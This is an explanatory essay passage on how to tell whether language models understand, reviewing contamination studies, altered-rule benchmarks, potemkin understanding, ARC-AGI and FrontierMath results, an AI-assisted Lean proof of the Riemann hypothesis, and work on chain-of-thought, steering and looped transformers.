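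Queloz and Beckmann openly revise the concept of understanding for machines, and they deliberately drop the expectation that these abilities occur together. If Claude understands preeclampsia in their sense, a doctor has some reason to trust its next question about this patient, but not yet to assume that its explanation describes how it chose that question.

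## Performance on tasks the training data did not contain

A doctor who can't look inside a model has to judge it by test results. These are hard to interpret when the model has trained on trillions of words, because the training text may include the test questions. A score of 90 percent could mean that the model can solve such problems, or that it saw most of the questions and their answers during training.

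### When the test is in the corpus

When training data contains test material, researchers call it contamination. It is usually accidental, because people post exam questions on websites and developers collect those pages with the rest of the web.

Developers often search the training data for strings of words that also appear in a test and delete the matches, but this misses reworded questions. Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. The usual filters did not catch these questions, and the small model scored about as well as GPT-4.

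Writing new questions is safer. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues commissioned more than 1,000 problems to match the school-level word problems of GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the original questions tended to drop more, as expected if they had memorized some of them. The leading models' scores hardly dropped. Contamination had inflated some scores, but it did not explain most of the models' ability.

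A new question can still be of a familiar kind. A model that has seen thousands of problems about the price of apples may be able to solve the next one just by applying a routine it has learned. So researchers have also altered known questions and changed the rules of familiar tasks.

### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy, Shunyu Yao and colleagues reasoned that a program trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

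"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13 percent when it was an improbable one. It also did better with a shift of 13 places, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with shifts that are rare in text. It was better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at an equally simple calculation with no common use.

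These results are good evidence that GPT-4 was not just carrying out the decoding procedure. They don't show that it had no procedure, because it decoded some improbable messages, which a model that only produced likely text could not have done. A year later, the same researchers tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better, especially on the rare versions of tasks, but was still more accurate when the answer was probable.

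### Familiar tasks with changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks. They asked models to add in base 9, to predict the output of a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and to judge chess openings on a board where knights and bishops had swapped places. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, because 7 + 2 makes nine, which carries a 1, and so does 2 + 6 + 1.

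GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit sums in base 10 and much worse in base 9. Across the tasks, models usually lost accuracy under the new rules but still did better than guessing. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill, combined with procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

The work on Llama's arithmetic suggests why base 9 would be hard, since the neurons that do its sums are suited to decimal numbers. A model can compute its sums and still depend heavily on the data, because the data determines which kind of sum it learns. People would be slower in base 9 too, but anyone who understands carrying can work out the answer with enough time.

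In *GSM-Symbolic*, Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) tested smaller changes. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, though GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. But with only 100 original problems, a score of 87 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain many of the smaller drops.

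Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190. Several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks lowered o1-preview's accuracy by 17.5 points. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini was the worst affected, dropping by about 65 points.

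School exercises rarely include numbers that aren't needed, so a habit of using every number works on most training examples. Children learn the same habit. Around 1980, researchers at IREM de Grenoble, a French institute for mathematics teaching, told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils combined the two numbers to get an answer. Failing such a question is therefore evidence of a shortcut, but people take that shortcut too.

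Newer models do better when standard test questions are altered. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that an OpenAI model could pass a standard test about false beliefs and then fail when a small change reversed the correct answer. When the bag in one story was made transparent, for instance, the model still said that a person would be wrong about what was in it. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) ran similar tests and found that current models did better on the altered stories than GPT-3 had, although two of the alterations remained particularly difficult. A version of Claude that reasons before answering did significantly better than the same model without that step.

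### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Another Apple team tested whether reasoning models could keep following a procedure as a problem grew. Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution has

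$$2^n - 1$$

moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, solved the small puzzles. On puzzles beyond a certain size, their accuracy fell to zero, and giving them the correct algorithm in the prompt barely helped. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it made a mistake after about four moves in a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river. The researchers suggested that the river puzzle is rarer in training data.

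In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply drafted with Claude, Alex Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the larger river puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three people, yet the scoring counted the models' answers as failures. The longest Hanoi solutions also ran into limits on output length. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, models wrote a correct one.

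Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models solved river puzzles that had solutions, even with more than 100 pairs. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, which takes only 255 moves, so output limits were not the whole explanation.

One would also expect a total collapse from small, independent errors. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time, it completes 255 moves in 77 percent of attempts, 1,023 moves in 36 percent, and the 32,767 moves for 15 disks practically never. The model could grasp the rule equally well at every size. But someone who understood the recursive pattern would probably check for slips, so the result reveals a weakness in how these models carried out a procedure they could describe.

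The "complete accuracy collapse" that Apple reported did not turn out to be a general limit on difficult reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts it with later results. Reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in a single attempt.

### Potemkin understanding

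Altering a question shows whether a skill extends to unfamiliar cases. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked instead for a gap between explaining a concept and using it. They named this gap after Potemkin villages, facades that supposedly had nothing behind them.

Their argument begins with why exams work for people. A person could in theory misunderstand the haiku in countless ways, but real misunderstandings are few and systematic. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few good questions can therefore rule out all the likely mistakes.

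In the paper's terms, an interpretation $f$ of a concept labels each possible example or statement as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. A keystone $S$ is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that gets them all right must be $f^*$. A model has potemkin understanding if

$$f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x \in S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*$$

A model can correctly answer the questions that would establish understanding in a person but get other questions about the same concept wrong. If models can misunderstand in ways that people never do, a test designed for people is not valid for models.

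In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o supplied "soft", but when asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

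To find out how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2 percent of the definitions correct. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models then had to classify examples, produce their own under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. Overall, the models got about 28 percent of the classifications wrong, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They failed on 40 percent each of the production and editing tasks.

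The paper's classification figure is 0.55 because the paper doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse. The post also halves the figures for production and editing, which the paper does not seem to have doubled, and so makes these results look better than they were.

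The post's main objection is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a correct definition as enough to show understanding, but students often memorize definitions without being able to apply them. The researchers reply that a person who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes given as examples in the paper. They also tested models that had to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and these models did only slightly better on further questions. This test was strict, however, because a model counted as understanding a concept only if it got 10 more questions right. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would do that in only 35 percent of cases.

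Another experiment checked models against their own answers, so it did not need human performance for comparison. The researchers had models produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 percent of the time. In a related test, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, answered correctly that they were third cousins, and then rejected its own answer.

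Such contradictions are hard to explain as a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept. One explanation is that the model can state the definition without having the concept. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) similarly argues that language models explain a task and carry it out through separate, uncoordinated pathways, and that this is a structural limit of the models.

The rival explanation is that the knowledge was present but poorer mechanisms overrode it, as Beckmann and Queloz think sometimes happens. GPT-4o evidently had the information that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. But "soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", so a tendency to continue the most recent sound may have outweighed the rule for the third line, though this is a guess because nobody traced the computation.

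If control is the problem, training that adds little new knowledge should help. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a rough comparison because both come from the same base model, but R1 received much more reinforcement learning. The table converts the doubled figures back to ordinary error rates.

| Model | Classification errors | Production errors | Editing errors | Self-contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
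| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

R1 contradicted itself less than V3, as the rival explanation predicts. But it was no better at producing examples and worse at editing them, so a lack of control cannot be the full explanation. Under both explanations, GPT-4o did not understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft", if understanding requires the right mechanism to control the answer, as Queloz and Beckmann hold. The explanations differ on whether the model had anything that better control could have put to use.

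### More combinations than examples

The failures show that performance depends on the data. But skills can be combined in far more ways than a training corpus can contain, which is a problem for the claim that models only repeat their data. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, treat each passage of text as drawing on several skills, such as irony, arithmetic or knowledge of boats. If there are 1,000 skills, there are about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ ways to choose six of them. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus contains roughly $9 \times 10^{10}$ passages of 60 tokens. Even if every passage showed ten skills, and therefore 210 combinations of six, the corpus would contain less than 2 percent of the possible combinations.

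Arora and Goyal assume that passages combine skills roughly at random. When a model's avoidable loss falls, it makes mistakes on fewer passages, and these mistakes can't all involve the same combinations of skills. They derive from this that if the avoidable loss falls by a factor of $k$, the model should become about as good at combinations of $k$ skills as it was at single skills, even if the training data doesn't contain those combinations. Real texts don't mix skills at random, though, and the theory doesn't identify the mechanism by which a model combines them.

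*Skill-Mix* (Dingli Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can combine skills in ways their training data probably did not contain. The researchers picked a topic and several skills at random, then asked models for a few sentences on the topic that used all the skills, such as a short text about sewing that contains a metaphor and a particular logical fallacy. GPT-4 often succeeded with five skills. The researchers calculated that many of these combinations were unlikely to occur in its training data. The calculation applies to the combinations as a group, so it cannot show that any particular text was new.

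In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced the answers of two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. The most influential documents contained the answer for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one.

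For simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the documents that influenced the models' answers almost never contained the answer. They tended to show how to do the calculation, with formulas, worked examples or computer code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem usually influenced answers to others with different numbers, and the models depended less on any single document than they did for factual questions. So more text can help by adding both facts to recall and demonstrations of methods. The researchers searched only a small sample of the corpus, and the tasks were easy.

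Evidence from inside models also separates recalling an answer from working it out. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who identified parameters that matter only for particular inputs. Removing these parameters stopped a model from reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but left intact most of its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a text it was given.

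Othello-GPT, a model trained on the board game Othello, is the clearest example of performance outside the training data, because the researchers chose exactly what to leave out. Kenneth Li and colleagues, whose experiments Beckmann and Queloz describe, trained it only on lists of moves. They picked one of the four possible opening moves and withheld every game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The model still made legal moves in those games. The researchers also found a record inside the model of which squares held whose disks. When they altered this record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Near the end of a game, however, it seemed to switch from the record to simpler rules of thumb.

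### Games without instructions

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that prior knowledge would help as little as possible. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Beckmann and Queloz wrote that people find these puzzles intuitive while language models typically struggle. They distinguished crystallized understanding, which training fixes in a model, from fluid understanding, which involves finding a new principle on the spot, and thought that models were much weaker at the fluid kind.

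ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The scores in the table come from *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
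| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

In July, GPT-5.6 had almost solved the grid puzzles but could do very little in the games. A sceptic could have cited this gap against the models, since it suggests that GPT-5.6's skill at finding rules was tied to a format. The gap disappeared within eight weeks for the best models, but Inkling 2 Small showed the same gap in November.

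ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, worked out how the objects in a game interacted and recorded this in a compact notation it invented while playing. One note gave the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. That median includes only people who completed the level, out of about 500 members of the public.

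The score depended on how the model could store its work. When Astra had to rely on notes it chose to keep, its best score was 62.7 percent. When the test system also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between turns, it reached 99.9 percent. The training and the games were the same, so someone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated what Astra could work out.

These results are strong evidence of what Beckmann and Queloz call fluid understanding. A fixed stock of answers would not help in an unfamiliar game, and a player that tried actions at random would need far more moves than a person. The results are also hard to reconcile with the claim in *Comprehension Without Competence* that language models are structurally unable to carry out the principles they can state. ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike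 most situations outside a test. Developers can also practise on the public example games, so the format is no longer new even if each hidden game is.

### Problems nobody had solved

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original math problems that mathematicians wrote for the test. Epoch AI, which runs it, keeps most of them unpublished to keep them out of training data. When the test launched in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2 percent of the problems. Benjamin Todd, a writer who follows AI forecasts, had predicted 32 percent by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he reports that models had reached 94 percent by September. OpenAI funded the test and has access to many of the problems, although Epoch AI held some back, so secrecy is a better safeguard against contamination for other companies' models than for OpenAI's.

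An open problem offers better protection, because no corpus can contain a solution that nobody has found. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer among larger numbers. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far that estimate can be from the true count.

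On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof's 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code people have ever written.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. The proof builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, which already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted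 the proof.

Memorization cannot explain this result, because nobody had put the parts of the proof together in this way before. Nor can stringing together plausible phrases, because Lean rejects any argument with an invalid step. Still, the proof depends heavily on existing mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of the reactions. The size of the corpus mattered because it supplied this earlier work.

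The proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge worked with it for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In a report that Torres summarizes, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts this with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which its model produced from a single prompt. Those results are less famous, but a human expert is less likely to have supplied the insight behind them.

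### Solving and understanding

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies' race to solve famous problems was harming their subject. One of them, Tao, published the declaration on his blog (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). The medallists accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, 2026).

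According to the Chinese news report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026), famous problems served as landmarks because solving one usually required a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea, sometimes for decades, until students could learn it. If companies optimize for the number of solved problems, they can determine whether statements are true or false faster than anyone can extract ideas from the results.

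The Riemann proof is a good example of this worry. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the checks establish that the hypothesis is true without explaining why. Nobody can yet give a short explanation.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. The proof that classifies all finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra, already fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen expects mathematicians to interpret AI proofs collectively, as they have with this one.

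Both sides are mainly discussing human understanding. The declaration claims that a solution no longer guarantees that people have gained an insight, not that Claude fails to understand its proofs. But its point about proxies also applies to the model, for the reason Mancoridis and colleagues give. A famous problem worked like a keystone. When a person solved one, mathematicians could infer that the person had understood something new, because they knew of no other way that people solve such problems. A model might solve one through a long search in which a checker rejects thousands of bad attempts. That would still take good judgement about what to try, but perhaps not the compact overview that people associate with a deep proof. Beckmann and Queloz regard the effort to explain many facts by few principles as a hallmark of mature human understanding, and think that models lack it.

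To test whether the model that helped find the proof understands it, we could ask the model which steps still work under a weaker assumption, or whether the central idea solves a related problem, and then check its answers. This would be more informative than the proof's length, because Lean code spells out details that a mathematician would skip, and the first human proof of a theorem is often much longer than later ones. *Why We Care About Understanding* argues that someone can get perfect scores on an exam without understanding the subject, and that we ask about understanding because we want to know how a person will cope with what comes next.

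The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers still lack good methods for finding out whether AI systems understand. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, who also can't explain how they do things. One of her cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out correct answers with his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they couldn't answer themselves, Hans failed. Pfungst found that the horse had been watching the questioner for signs of when to stop.

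Altered word problems and hidden games apply Pfungst's method to language models by removing a cue that could have produced the right answer without the skill. An unsolved problem removes the most obvious cue, since nobody knows the answer. A mathematician who works with a model for months can still reveal which ideas look promising, so results that took a single prompt are probably better evidence of the skill.

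## More computation with the same training

GPT-6 Astra did far better at unfamiliar games when the test system preserved its hidden reasoning between turns, although its training was the same. Comparisons like this change how much a model computes before it answers while keeping what it has learned the same, or nearly the same. If models simply retrieved stored answers, the extra computation would add little.

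### A fixed number of steps per token

A forward pass in Olmo 3 32B goes through 64 layers, whether the question is "what is 2 + 2?" or a competition problem. A longer question takes more arithmetic, but the model processes its tokens in parallel, so the number of steps that can build on one another stays the same. Queloz and Beckmann cite Jacob Andreas's argument that models would get little done in a single pass without sometimes relying on quick rules of thumb.

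Information within a pass also moves in only one direction, from the first layer to the last. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), had long believed that thought depends on loops, in which a process's output feeds back into it. In The Economist in 2022, he described asking GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time. It answered October 2016, and he concluded that the program had no idea what it was talking about. A year later he told the interviewer Amy Jo Kim that he would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network whose signals go only one way, and that this showed how naive he had been. He remained critical of the models' writing, and that July in The Atlantic he dismissed an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice.

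Hofstadter's description fits a single pass, but a model that writes a long answer has a loop, because each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next pass.

### What written steps make possible

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, 2 and 4, 2 and 5, and finally 1 and 2. The ball moves to position 3, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, then moves to 2 and ends at 1. Working out where the ball is after each swap requires knowing where it was before. If the first swap had been 1 and 4, the ball would have ended at position 5.

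A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap only has to combine the last position with the next swap, which gives 50 possible cases. A model that must answer immediately has to process the whole sequence in one pass. It can't have stored every answer, since there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of 20 swaps. It could instead merge neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then merge those in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the sequence, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds. But the model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many rounds it can do and so how long a sequence it can handle this way.

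In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved how the range of problems that transformers, the type of network language models use, can solve grows with the number of steps they write. The cups are an example of a finite-state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state with each symbol it reads.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
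|---|---|
| None | Not the five cups, for sequences of every length |
| About log *n* | Little more than with none |
| About *n* | Every finite-state machine, including the cups |
| About *n*² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

The negative results rely on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results assume an idealized form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its vectors. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues for networks that store numbers with finite precision. The result is that writing steps lets a network with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

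These theorems guarantee that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. They also concern inputs of unlimited length. If each of Olmo's 64 layers could do one round of merging, the model could in principle follow $2^{64}$ swaps without writing anything. Its parameters would have to encode the result of combining any two of the 120 possible arrangements of five cups. The theorems therefore don't explain why a particular model loses track of the ball after 20 swaps. For some other problems, such as working out whether a set of if-then rules contradicts itself, nobody knows a comparable way to save steps.

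### A thousand examples and the word "Wait"

For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba chat model, on 1,000 difficult questions with chains of thought written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. An automatic grader marked only 53.6 percent of Gemini's solutions correct, so the examples were not a reliable source of new mathematics. Even so, the trained model solved 15 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, up from 8 before training.

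The researchers then varied the model's thinking time without further training. They inserted the marker that ends the thinking to shorten it, or blocked that marker and added the word "Wait" to lengthen it. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and would have stopped there, but after "Wait" it counted again and found three. With this method, the model solved 17 of the AIME problems. On GPQA, the science test, the original model scored 49.0 percent, the trained one 56.6 percent, and the trained one with longer thinking 59.6 percent.

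The parameters stayed the same, so the small gain, from 15 to 17 problems, must come from the added tokens. Forcing the model to continue more than about six times brought no further improvement, and sometimes the model repeated itself.

Longer chains were not always better either. When the researchers drew chains at random until one was shorter than a set limit, accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect that chains are often short when the model finds the right approach at once and long when it goes wrong and has to backtrack.

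The larger gain, from 8 to 15, reflects both new training and more computation, since the examples also taught the model to think at length. Muennighoff and colleagues believe that pretraining on trillions of tokens had already supplied the ability to reason and that the 1,000 examples activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion. The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 available examples gave 16 correct answers, while training on a random 1,000 gave 11.

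### Steering a base model

If a base model can already reason after pretraining, it should be possible to bring out that ability without changing the model's parameters. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried this with nine pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025).

The researchers first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains of thought into between 5 and 15 categories, according to the model's internal states. A category might be checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal state. They then ran the two models together. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the reasoning model's internal state determined which vector to add.

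The table shows results for two reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero learned by reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill learned by distillation, imitating chains of thought written by a stronger model. MATH500 is a set of competition math problems.

| Reasoning model | Test | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
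| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill 32B | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| R1-Distill 32B | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed about 76 percent of the gap on average, although it affected only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. For the distilled models, it closed 11 percent. Steering the base model with random vectors of the same length made it perform worse than it did without steering. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already take, while distillation teaches new ones.

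However, the reasoning model ran alongside the base model throughout and determined where to intervene, and the researchers had trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's choices. The experiment is good evidence that the base model could carry out the reasoning steps, but it had help in choosing them.

The result for distilled models seems to conflict with the result for s1, which also learned by imitation, though its training supposedly only activated abilities it already had. The amount of training may explain the difference, because R1-Distill imitated 800,000 examples and s1 only 1,000. Venhoff and colleagues also say their vectors may not have captured what the distilled models do.

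*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a similar difference between having a representation and using it. A vector computed from a base model's states made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model itself.

### Running the same layers again

A chain of thought sends little information back to the first layer, because each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. A looped model sends its whole internal state back and runs the same layers again before producing a token, so it gets more steps of computation without more parameters or text.

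Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained looped models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller one has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, which it runs four times. It does about as well as an ordinary Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. This saves memory but not arithmetic, since four runs through 1.4 billion parameters take about as many operations as one run through 5.6 billion.

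The researchers used much smaller networks to test separately how networks store knowledge and how they use it. To measure storage, they trained networks on invented biographies. Looped and ordinary networks both stored about two bits per parameter, so the extra computation did not help the looped networks store more facts.

To test how well they could use what they had learned, the networks were given nested arithmetic problems modulo 23 and had to answer without writing any steps. For example, (7 × 5) + 4 is 39, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. On the longest problems, with 24 operations, a three-layer network got 11.0 percent right. A network that ran three layers four times got 92.2 percent. An ordinary network with 12 separate layers, which does the same amount of computation, got 34.8 percent.

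The last comparison shows that something besides the amount of computation mattered. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a network with separate layers must learn the same operation again at each depth, while a looped network learns it once and reuses it. *CHASE* (2026) found the same pattern in a different type of network, where four layers run six times did better than 24 separate layers.

The next table shows how the larger Ouro model, with 2.6 billion parameters, performed with different numbers of loops. Its developers trained it with four.

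| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, base version | 51.6% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| AIME 2024, reasoning version | 3.0% | 52.0% | 70.3% | 64.7% | 56.3% | 39.0% |

Each row uses the same parameters in every column. The first few loops improve results greatly, but on the AIME problems eight loops give worse results than two. More loops help only up to about the number used in training.

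Recalling a fact can take several loops too. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained eight-loop models on invented biographies and measured how well they could read the facts from the internal state after each loop. With 20,000 people, nearly all the information was readable after about four loops, and with 100,000 people, after about seven. But when the researchers trained models to answer after every loop, the facts were readable after the first, so recall doesn't inherently need many loops.

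Chains of facts are different, because each lookup needs the result of the previous one. Massoli and colleagues studied a model that answers questions like "who is the teacher of the instructor of A?", sometimes with ten or more links. The intermediate people appeared in the model's internal state in the right order. When the researchers replaced the representation of one of these people with that of someone else, the later people and the final answer changed to match. When the replacement represented the same person but came from a chain that had reached them by a different route, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5 percent of cases. The model was evidently using each intermediate result to find the next.

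### Seven million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model is an extreme attempt to replace size with repeated computation. The model, introduced in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), has two layers and 7 million parameters. It trains only on puzzles and is not a language model. It keeps the question, a current answer and a set of working notes as vectors. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

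The tiny network scored 44.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the two tests with coloured grids. A network with 27 million parameters that answered in one pass scored 21.0 and 0 percent. DeepSeek-R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many parameters as the tiny network, scored 15.8 and 1.3 percent. The work won first place in the ARC Prize's paper awards, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Leading language models have since nearly solved both tests, however. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, doubling the tiny network's layers while keeping the total computation about the same made it worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network fitted its 1,000 training puzzles too closely.

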